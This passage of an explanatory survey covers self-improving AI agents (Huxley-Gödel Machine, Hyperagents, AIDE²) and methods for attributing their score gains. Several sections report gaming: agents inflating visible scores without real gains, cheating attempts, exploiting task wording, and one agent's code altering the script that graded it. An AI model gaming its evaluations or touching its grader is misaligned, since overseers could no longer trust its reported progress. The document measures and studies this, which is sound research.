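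These correlations show that a high score is an unreliable sign of good descendants, but they probably overstate the problem. The first agent may have one of the lowest scores, but every other agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent in the whole search (unless nothing beats the first agent). Other early agents have a similar advantage because they had more time to produce descendants. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of attempts to produce a successor.

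HGM's advantage in the final scores is also small. Starting from the same agent and using 800 task attempts, DGM reached 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and HGM reached 56.7%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, DGM scored 27.1% and HGM 30.5%, also a difference of about two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger. HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with DGM's 1,231, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

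A longer HGM search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the resulting agent scored 40.1% and the first agent scored 34.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over to new tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that proofs use no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount. HGM can only estimate these prospects from past results, so the theorem explains why it makes sense to measure the clade but doesn't guarantee that HGM chooses well.

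### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

DGM's focus on coding becomes a problem on other kinds of work, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, wouldn't obviously make an agent better at editing code. DGM also chooses what to change using a prompt that people wrote for coding agents.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this part editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task solver and an improver, and the improver can rewrite both. At the start, the task solver makes a single model call, and the improver's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The improver has access to earlier results and the number of rounds remaining. As in DGM, the search keeps an archive and the model's weights stay frozen.

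Across five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to DGM's result. The difference from DGM was larger outside coding. In one experiment, each agent had to both predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot is trained to do.

| System | Paper decisions correct (%) | Robot task (score) |
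|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| DGM with its coding prompt | 0 | 0.000 |
| DGM with a prompt rewritten for these jobs | 59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first improver kept fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 71 | 0.372 |

All scores come from held-out tests, and all but the first agent's are medians of five runs. In the robot test, the agent had to write a formula that rewarded height after practicing only on formulas for walking. The hyperagents usually wrote formulas that made the robot jump, whereas an obvious formula makes it stand as tall as it can.

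The zeros for paper decisions are misleading because the first agent gave its decisions in a format that the grader couldn't read. During the search, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. A rise from about 50% to 71% therefore describes the gain in judgment better than a rise from 0% to 71%. Some of that gain may still be recall, since the conference decisions are public.

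Hyperagents clearly beat the version with a fixed improver, which suggests editing the improver helped. But Hyperagents' lead over the DGM version with the rewritten prompt could have been due to chance. For these two jobs, letting the agent change its improver worked about as well as having people adapt it.

### Moving the improver to a new job

To measure improving ability separately, Zhang and colleagues fix the improver and let it make k new task solvers. They then pick the one with the best score on validation tasks and compare it with the starting solver on separate test tasks:

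imp@k = J(selected task solver) − J(starting task solver).

If the starting solver gets 20% right and the selected one gets 45%, imp@k is 25 points. A strong starting solver doesn't raise imp@k by itself, because its score is subtracted, and it can lower imp@k by leaving less room to improve.

Hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots were given 50 rounds on a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The grader receives the problem, a student's solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines. It must choose one of four grades and scores a point when it matches the human expert. All the starting solvers scored zero. The median imp@50 was 0 points with the original improver and 63 with the transferred hyperagents. Agents from the DGM version with the rewritten prompt gained nothing in the same kind of test.

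Zhang and colleagues transferred the agents whose descendants had improved on them the most, rather than simply the highest scorers. They gave less weight to later generations, so a child's 20-point lead over its ancestor counted as 12 points and a grandchild's as 7.2. Like HGM's clade measure, this rule selects for agents that produce good successors.

A transferred hyperagent brings both its improver and its task solver, so either could have caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues separated them by undoing the changes to one part at a time:

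| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 (points) | Results of the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 |
| Task solver only | 10 | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 |
| Improver only | 62 | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 |
| Both parts | 63 | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 |

This is a removal test on the improver. Every run with the transferred improver gained at least 54 points, whether or not it also had the transferred task solver. Only one of the ten runs without the transferred improver gained more than 19. The improver stayed fixed during these 50 rounds, so it couldn't have learned the new job by rewriting itself. It had already become better at improving task solvers, including for a job it had never worked on.

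It is harder to say how much better the transferred improvers were, because the starting solvers again scored zero for giving grades in the wrong format. An improver could gain many points just by noticing and fixing the format, without improving the grading itself. The run that gained 56 points with only the transferred task solver suggests that even the original improver could do well once the format was no longer a problem. The transferred improvers may mainly have been more reliable at finding why a score was zero. That is a useful skill, but 63 points is a poor estimate of how much they improved the solvers' mathematical judgment.

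A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. When the improver could keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61% and transferred ones reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience gave the search a head start, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better final grader.

The improvers had added tools for recording scores and notes about past changes. In one note, the improver described an agent with 63% accuracy as too harsh on papers and another with 61% as better balanced, and proposed combining their approaches. After a later agent began accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the improver recorded the mistake and wrote stricter criteria. The improver therefore got better partly by remembering what it had tried. Nobody has run the transfer test with these records switched off, so their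 share of the gain is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the transferred improver a good grader to start from, ProofAutoGrader, which people had designed for this benchmark. They let the whole system evolve for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while average error fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. The new grader correctly identified more of the partly or almost correct solutions, but the share of fully correct solutions it identified fell by 6 percentage points. It could therefore be a worse choice for a competition where identifying fully correct solutions matters most.

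### What the hyperagents could not change

The hyperagents could edit their prompts, tools, records and control code, and change how often they called the model. They couldn't edit the model's weights, the tasks, the grader or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also couldn't change how the search chose parents. Keeping the grader fixed serves the same purpose as Samuel's fixed value for being ahead in pieces.

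The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight:

w = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m)))] × [1 / (1 + n)],

where a is the agent's score from 0 to 1, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of about 0.12, while one that scores 0.40 and has none gets about 0.38. The search is about three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, because it has already tried the stronger one several times.

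In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon came up with a version of a standard method that adds a bonus for options tried less often. The average score on the paper and robot tests was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the rule written by people. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that agents can design a sensible rule, but not that their rules improve scores.

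The imp@50 measure holds the number of rewrites equal but not the amount of computation, because an evolved hyperagent may call the model more often than the original, up to a time limit. A run of 100 rounds on the paper and robot tasks used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for the rewriting. Performance stopped rising within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

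### How much of the improvement people still design

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that most self-improving agents depend on loops that people designed. They call the control of learning metacognition and divide it into three parts: knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether it worked. Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions as it learns, and extrinsic when people or a fixed program make them.

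Their examples show how an agent can control some parts and not others. STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer. People decide in advance which problems the model gets and how it learns from them. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next challenge, but learns every skill in the same way.

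Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the loop. For example, a method that relies on known answers may be applied to a task that has none, or an agent may learn to write solutions that its own checks can no longer evaluate. They acknowledge that the advantage of intrinsic control still needs systematic testing.

The DGM and Hyperagents experiments, published later, provide part of that test. As advocates of intrinsic control would predict, DGM's coding prompt was useless for reviewing papers until people rewrote it. The hyperagents adapted without that help. But the rewritten prompt did about as well as the hyperagents, and the hand-written rule for choosing parents had the highest average. So far, the evidence that intrinsic control saves human work is stronger than the evidence that it produces better agents.

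People also keep making large improvements to the loop themselves. DGM and HGM show the editing agent one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also lets it compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt at a task with a related agent's. For example, if an agent fails two tasks because it never runs the tests, it can spot the shared cause more easily when it has both records. With the same model and 200 task attempts each, HGM raised the score on a set of Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 77.9%, while the new method raised it to 93.2%.

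Liu and colleagues then tested both agents, without further changes, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. HGM's agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, and the other rose to 26.7%. The 27-point gain on Polyglot therefore did not show that HGM's agent had become better at software work in general. Both results come from small sets of tasks and few searches. When they removed the comparisons with relatives but kept those between two tasks, the new method scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM, which uses neither. Unless comparing two tasks lowers scores by itself, differences of a few points between these searches are probably noise.

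Liu and van der Schaar prefer to divide the work between people and the agent, because an agent in full control could get stuck in a loop that produces no improvement, or pursue goals that people don't share. For instance, people could set the goals and limits while the agent decides how to learn within them. Hyperagents roughly follows this arrangement, because people choose the tasks and the grader and the agent controls most of the rest. The developers of AIDE², a research agent, also improved it using scores they hid from it.

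They propose testing intrinsic control by giving an agent an unfamiliar task and measuring how quickly it learns. The Olympiad grading experiment is a test of this kind. They also suggest testing each part separately, for example by asking an agent to predict which tasks it will find hard, or by checking whether it passed over a better way to learn. Such tests could show whether the transferred improvers were better at diagnosing failures, choosing changes or writing the code.

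## AIDE²: a research agent improved under hidden scores

The Hyperagents experiments suggest that an improver can carry its skill to a new job, but they didn't hold the amount of computation equal. AIDE², which the company Weco AI presented in September 2026, gives every version of its agent the same budget in dollars and keeps or rejects each change based on scores the agent never sees. The agent does research on code by editing a program, running it, measuring the result and trying again. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that after eight days of automatic rewriting, the agent matched or beat one that people had developed for two years.

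### Two loops and two sets of scores

In the inner loop, a research agent a receives a task, for example a program that trains a model to recognize bird calls, and a score it can check as it works. Each new version of the program depends on the earlier versions and their visible scores:

xᵢ = a(x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; visible scores of x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The agent continues until it has spent the task's budget, which covers both the model's text and the cost of running the programs. It then hands in one version, and a script scores that version on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores over T tasks:

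g(a) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T,

where hₜ is the hidden score of the version it handed in for task t. Srikanth and colleagues ran each task several times and averaged the results.

The agent is itself a program, so the outer loop can improve it in the same way. An outer agent A reads the earlier agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one so far:

aₖ = A(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁; g(a₀), …, g(aₖ₋₁)).

The rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Suppose the current agent has hidden scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70 on three tasks, which average to a grade of 0.70. A rewrite raises all three visible scores, but its hidden scores are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.69, which average to 0.67. The current agent is therefore kept.

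The first inner agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an older Weco agent. It always built on its highest-scoring program and included the full history of its attempts in every prompt for a new program. The outer agent, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, stayed the same throughout the run. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while every inner agent used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks came from three areas: training machine-learning models, solving programming puzzles where a solution can always get a little better, and improving the prompts and control code of other agents.

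### What the design rules out

The hidden scores guard against an agent that only gets better at raising the scores it can see. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of runs and finds that the share with a visible gain but no real gain was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, so a search that relied on those scores could have kept them.

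AIDE² fixes the budget, so an agent can't improve by spending more. Unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, extra attempts at a task have to improve results enough to justify their cost. The outer agent repeatedly proposed asking the model several times and combining the answers, but none of these rewrites survived. It noted in its analyses that the extra calls used money that could have paid for more search steps.

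The models stay fixed, so a better model can't explain the gain, and the varied tasks make a trick that works on only one of them less valuable. But the outer agent reads the hidden grades, and the search selects on them 99 times, so the results on outside benchmarks matter more than the grades.

A score also has to be consistent. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested another research agent on 30 machine-learning contests and measured the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the agent reached 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When the agent chose its own test data and reported its own scores, it reached 56.8% after 24 hours and did not improve with two more days of work, finishing at 56.3%.

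Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, rather than agents memorizing the data. As evidence, they report that it hardly mattered whether they picked the final solution using the data that had guided the search or data that had played no part in it. Their comparison simultaneously changes who computes the score, whether the data stay the same, and whether the agent sees the answers, so it doesn't show how much hiding the answers contributed by itself.

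### The eight-day run

Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, raised the grade. Together they increased it from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The average accepted rewrite added about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so some of the seven accepted rewrites may have been accepted through luck. A lucky grade can also make the system reject a real improvement later. If an agent with a true average of 0.740 gets a grade of 0.755, a later rewrite with a true average of 0.750 will probably score lower, and the system will reject it. The final 0.778 is the highest of many noisy grades, so it probably overstates the final agent's true average.

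One change may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. In one task, the hidden scoring script failed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. Even so, the agent's code could affect the script that graded it, which independent grading should prevent. The outside benchmarks don't include this task, so the patch can't explain the gains there.

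Most of the other changes concern how the agent searches and what it rereads. AIDE₈₅ labels each program with one of five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It usually picks the next strategy with a standard rule that favors strategies that have produced good results and those it has tried less often. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy. This lets the agent switch strategies without starting again when one stops producing gains.

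AIDE₈₅ reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. If at least 15% of its programs have crashed, the prompt also includes up to three common error messages. By the end of a typical run, its prompts were 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts let the agent take more steps on a fixed budget. For example, if each step costs 5 cents for the prompt and 5 cents to run the program, $5 pays for 50 steps, or about 90 if the prompt is a tenth as long.

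The run changed the harness, including how the agent remembers earlier attempts within a task, but not the weights of Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody has switched these changes off one at a time, so it isn't clear which produced the gain. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new code may do nothing useful.

### Four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested AIDE₀, AIDE₈₅, the human-built agent and AIDE₄₇, the best agent at the halfway point, on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning contests. FML-Bench uses code from machine-learning research, and the WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based forecasting program. The table gives averages with one standard error.

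| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

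AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four, by more than the errors would easily explain. This is good evidence of real improvement, because the tasks were new and both agents worked under the same limits. The agents used a second model for the weather task and a third for FML-Bench, so the new harness didn't depend on Gemini 3 Flash.

The comparison with the human-built agent is less one-sided. AIDE₈₅ was far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀ there, so two years of development had apparently not helped with this kind of task. On MLE-Bench, the lead of 0.014 is about as large as its standard error, and on FML-Bench the two were level. FML-Bench limits the number of steps rather than the cost, so an agent doesn't gain extra steps by keeping its prompts short.

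On the weather task, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same kind of change to the forecasting program in all three runs. AIDE₀ and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The new agents therefore more reliably found a solution that the older agents could sometimes find, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because the comparison covers only one task and three runs.

AIDE₄₇ scored slightly higher than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and the weather task, but both differences could be due to chance. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

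These errors describe how much one finished agent varies when it repeats a task, not how much the result would vary if someone ran the whole eight-day search again. Both evolved agents in the table come from the run with the most accepted rewrites, so the average search may produce a weaker agent.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE₀. But on MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ made no measurable difference to Fable 5. Part of AIDE₀'s weakness at the larger budget came from a simple fault. In 48 of its ALE-Bench runs, the history outgrew the model's context and the run ended early.

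### Fewer empty gains

Selecting agents by score could produce agents that are good at gaming scores. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this by having the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task the search had never used. They counted a result as gamed if the program looked faster in its own test but crashed or lost most of that advantage in real use. The gaming rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

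The rate fell from 21 of 38 cases to 12, and AIDE₈₅ led the human-built agent by only three cases. The measure also counts failures that involve no attempt to cheat, such as a program that is fast in a test but slow in use.

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a sentence that AIDE₈₅ adds whenever it asks the model for code, saying that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Another rewrite added a rule against choosing programs with suspiciously high scores, but a replay of the outside tests showed that this rule never changed a choice. Rerunning the test without the added sentence would show whether the agent had become better at research or had only received a useful reminder.

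### Whether the new agent improves agents better

Throughout the main run, the human-built agent wrote the changes. The inner agents got better at research, but none became the outer agent. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs started with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent.

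The average final grade was 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ improved the agents and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. AIDE₄₇ came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so AIDE₄₇ may improve agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each had only three runs. More runs, followed by outside tests of every final agent, would have cost too much.

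AIDE₄₇ had outperformed the human-built agent on most of the outside research tasks, so it could reasonably have been expected to be a much better improver too. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments had already shown that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of the quality of its descendants. The ignition test also had no runs with AIDE₀ as the outer agent, so it can't show whether the inner agent had become a better improver than it was at the start. Hyperagents made that comparison by transferring the improver.

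The word "improvement" in the paper's title is well supported. "Self" fits less well, because another agent wrote every accepted change in the main run, although it has much the same design as the agents it rewrote. In the ignition test, AIDE₄₇ did begin by rewriting its own code, and its changes raised the grade. "Recursive" is true of the code, because each rewrite starts from the last accepted one. But in Samuel's checkers program, Beta also inherited Alpha's formula and passed it on to the next version, and that doesn't show that the program had become better at learning. So far there is no evidence that the improvements AIDE² found make the next ones easier to find.

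### Agents that build agents from nothing

Agents do much worse when they have to design another agent from scratch in a single session. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for one of five kinds of task. The coding agent could test its design on practice problems while working, and a script then ran the finished agent on hidden problems. Every finished agent had to use the same small model as the human-written agent it competed with, so a coding agent couldn't win by choosing a stronger model.

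| Type of task | Human-written agent (%) | Best agent-written average (%) | Designers above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.3 | 78.3 | 2 of 7 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7 | 57.2 | 0 of 7 |
| Programming contests | 55.5 | 55.7 | 1 of 7 |
| Software bugs | 63.7 | 60.9 | 0 of 9 |
| Command-line work | 32.6 | 39.3 | 2 of 9 |

Only 5 of 39 combinations of designer and task type beat the human-written agent on average over three runs, and Claude models produced four of the five. In the first three rows, the human-written agent was minimal and used a standard prompt, so failing to beat it looks worse. For software bugs and command-line work, it was an established framework that experts had refined.

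The results also varied between runs. Agents that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the science questions scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Some agents scored zero because they didn't save their answers as they worked and lost everything when time ran out. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points, while that of the human-written agents never exceeded 5.3. An audit found attempts to cheat in five trials, though none raised a score.

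Claude Opus 4.7 drove the outer agent in AIDE² and was also the strongest designer overall for software bugs and command-line work in the Meta-Agent Challenge, so the choice of model doesn't explain the contrast between the two. AIDE² began with a working agent, and a bad proposal used up only one of 99 attempts. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the designer itself had to choose which version to keep, based on practice problems it could see. Lu and colleagues found that weak designers often settled on a poor plan early and then spent their time on small repairs. An outer loop with a reliable score limits the damage from such choices, so much of AIDE²'s success may be due to the testing procedure that people built around it.

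### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

AI laboratories run a similar loop on a much larger scale, with people involved. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes by September. But only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code into the main program came from work with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI more often or rewrote important parts themselves.

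A large share of the code can coexist with a small effect on progress. Huxiu refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast. Large training runs take months, and the lab also has to wait for chips, electricity and data centers.

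On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

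Both statements can be true. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between them, or it may have contributed a lot while other limits held back overall progress. The lack of a significant speed-up doesn't prove that AI contributed little. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so progress might have slowed without AI's help. But four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, because a lab can release several versions of one generation close together. To measure AI's contribution, you would need to know how far the same people would have got with the same computers and no AI, and no lab has published such a comparison.

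### Inventing new methods

Building a better model also takes new ideas. In earlier experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents struggled to come up with any, possibly because they focused on code changes others had already proposed. The company then gave newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best all resembled published ones.

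Many of the changes in AIDE₈₅ also follow familiar ideas, such as trying neglected options and summarizing a long history. Combining known methods can produce large gains when an agent can use a clear score to tell which combination works. These gains are weaker evidence that an agent can find a new idea when there is nothing similar to copy.

Models can do very well when the goal is narrow. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 set the fastest time on a standard exercise, training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. As the title suggests, the model was also good at exploiting the wording of the task.

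Open research may fare worse when people judge it than when it is scored automatically. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which researchers graded agents' papers on questions from the researchers' own work and rejected them. A reviewer can judge whether the question was worth pursuing and whether the experiment answers it, neither of which AIDE² measures.

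### Why a better successor doesn't mean that the model learned

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training almost by itself. Sol was part of the improver, but the training changed only Luna's weights. There would be no reason to expect Sol's own score to change if it took the same test before and after the project, with the same harness and an empty memory store.

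Sol could have learned from the project in other ways. It might have saved notes on failed experiments and used them to train the next model more efficiently, or the developers might have trained Sol on records of the work. Either would change Sol, and a removal test could show whether the change helped. Luna's success can't show whether Sol learned anything, just as a student's exam result doesn't show whether the teacher did.

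We can still reasonably say that a series of models learns if each one passes something on to the next, but that claim is about the whole development process, including the people, the computers and the older models. A company can also produce a better successor by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, even if no model has become better at research.

To separate the model's part, let C(M) be the gain in the successor's score that comes from M's help:

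C(M) = J(successor built with M's help) − J(successor built without it),

with the same people, time and money in both cases. A positive C(M) means that the model is useful for building AI. Progress that feeds on itself needs more than that. If M₁ helps to build M₂, then M₂ must be a better builder than M₁ when both start from the same point, so C(M₂) must be larger than C(M₁).

OpenAI's assessment of Sol and Luna shows that the two questions can have different answers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that neither model reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, even though Sol could do much of the work of training Luna. Comparing C(M₁) with C(M₂) would require building several successors, each with a full training run. Srikanth and colleagues tried a far cheaper comparison, on an agent's code alone, but six runs were too few to settle it.

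## A worked test of one agent that claims to have improved

AIDE²'s main run changed only the agent's code, but in ordinary use several parts of an agent often change at once. The example here is an invented agent, with invented scores, that handles customer requests for an online shop.

The agent completes 50% of the developer's 200 test tasks at the start of a month and 62% at the end. During the month, the developer replaces the agent's model with a newly trained one, and the agent rewrites part of its own code and fills an empty memory store with notes. The agent also begins to make twice as many model calls per task. The developer uses the same 200 tasks to decide which changes to keep.

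### Fresh tasks and an equal budget

The testers write 2,000 new tasks of the same kind. The old agent scores 50% on these and the new one 59%, so 3 points of the original 12-point gain don't carry over. The testers then let the old agent use as many model calls as the new one, by attempting each task twice and choosing between the results. Its score rises to 52%, so extra computation explains another 2 points. That leaves 7 points for the new model, code and notes. This split depends on how the old agent uses its extra calls, since an inefficient method would make the new agent look better than it is.

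*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the gains of real agents in a similar way. The researchers gave the original harness the same computation as the rewritten one. They also looked for shortcuts in the rewritten harness that work only on the benchmark, disabled them, and measured how far the score fell. In the 21 settings where the score had clearly risen, such shortcuts explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. In one household simulator, the rewritten harness for a very small model contained a table of where objects are usually found, and the harness solved every task used in the search without calling the model.

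The gain left after these deductions is only an upper limit on the real improvement, because the search for shortcuts can miss some. In two settings, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no benefit from extra computation, yet the rewritten harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Inspecting the code therefore can't replace testing the agent on new tasks.

### Old and new parts in every combination

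To divide the remaining 7 points among the parts, the testers run all eight combinations of old and new parts on the 2,000 fresh tasks, giving each combination the same budget. This is called a factorial comparison.

| Fresh tasks completed (%) | Without notes | With the month's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old code | 52 | 55 |
| Old model, new code | 54 | 55 |
| New model, old code | 57 | 54 |
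| New model, new code | 61 | 59 |

The notes raise the old agent's score by 3 points but lower the fully updated agent's by 2, perhaps because they contain warnings about mistakes that the old model made and the new one doesn't. The new model and the new code add 5 and 2 points separately but 9 together. This could happen if the code contained a tool that only the new model could use properly.

Because the parts interact, the credit for each depends on the order in which you add them. One fair convention, the Shapley value, averages a part's effect over every possible order, of which there are six here. The notes add 3 points in the two orders where they come first and subtract 2 in the two where they come last. They subtract 3 when added after only the model and add 1 when added after only the code. These six effects sum to zero, so the notes' average is zero. The same calculation gives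 the model 4 points and the code 3.

| Source of the reported gain | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't carry over to fresh tasks | 3 | 25% |
| More computation | 2 | 17% |
| New model | 4 | 33% |
| New code | 3 | 25% |
| Notes | 0 | 0% |

The notes can have an effect even when their share is zero. The combinations are more useful than the shares for deciding what to do next, and they suggest running the new agent without its notes.

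The testers also replace the notes in the fully updated agent with irrelevant text of equal length. The agent then scores 61%, the same as without notes, so the loss comes from the notes' content, not the prompt's length. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends at least three versions for any test of memory, and warns that the result of removing a part holds only for the configuration tested. In this case, a test on the old agent alone would have supported keeping the notes.

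Interactions this large also occur in real agents. In one test from *ClawsBench* (2026), which measures how well agents do office work, two additions to a harness raised the success rate by 47 and 54 points when used separately. Their combined effect was 51 points less than the sum, because either one alone solved most of the tasks that the other could. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports a combined effect larger than the sum. Feeding results back to an agent's stored facts raised its score by 0.7 points and feeding them back to its skills lowered it by 2.5, but doing both raised it by 3.5. This 5.3-point interaction could be chance, because with 600 attempts per version its standard error is about 4 points if the attempts are independent.

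Removing notes one at a time can miss harmful ones. Suppose two notes each contain an instruction to promise delivery by Friday, and either is enough to make the agent do so. Removing only one changes nothing. *MeClear* (2026) proves that both notes then appear harmless, although averaging over the orders in which they could be removed assigns each of them half the damage. *UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the value of whole sets of notes by running the agent with and without them. On a test of when to use memory, this did about 9 points better than scoring each note separately.

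During all these runs, the testers must prevent the agent from saving anything new, or later tasks would benefit from earlier ones. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out strict rules for this. When memory is off, every run gets a new session and a new working directory, and no run shares a cache or history with another. The design has 264 combinations of 4 harnesses, 11 models, 3 ways of supplying skills and 2 memory settings. So far it has only four tasks and no results. Even with three runs per task, four tasks are too few to show how an agent would do on others.

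### How many tasks a fair test needs

Scores also vary by chance, so the testers need enough tasks to distinguish a real gain from luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, with the usual settings, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × V / d²,

where n is the number of tasks, d the gain to detect and V the variance of the difference between the two versions on one task. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size d, which is called 80% power.

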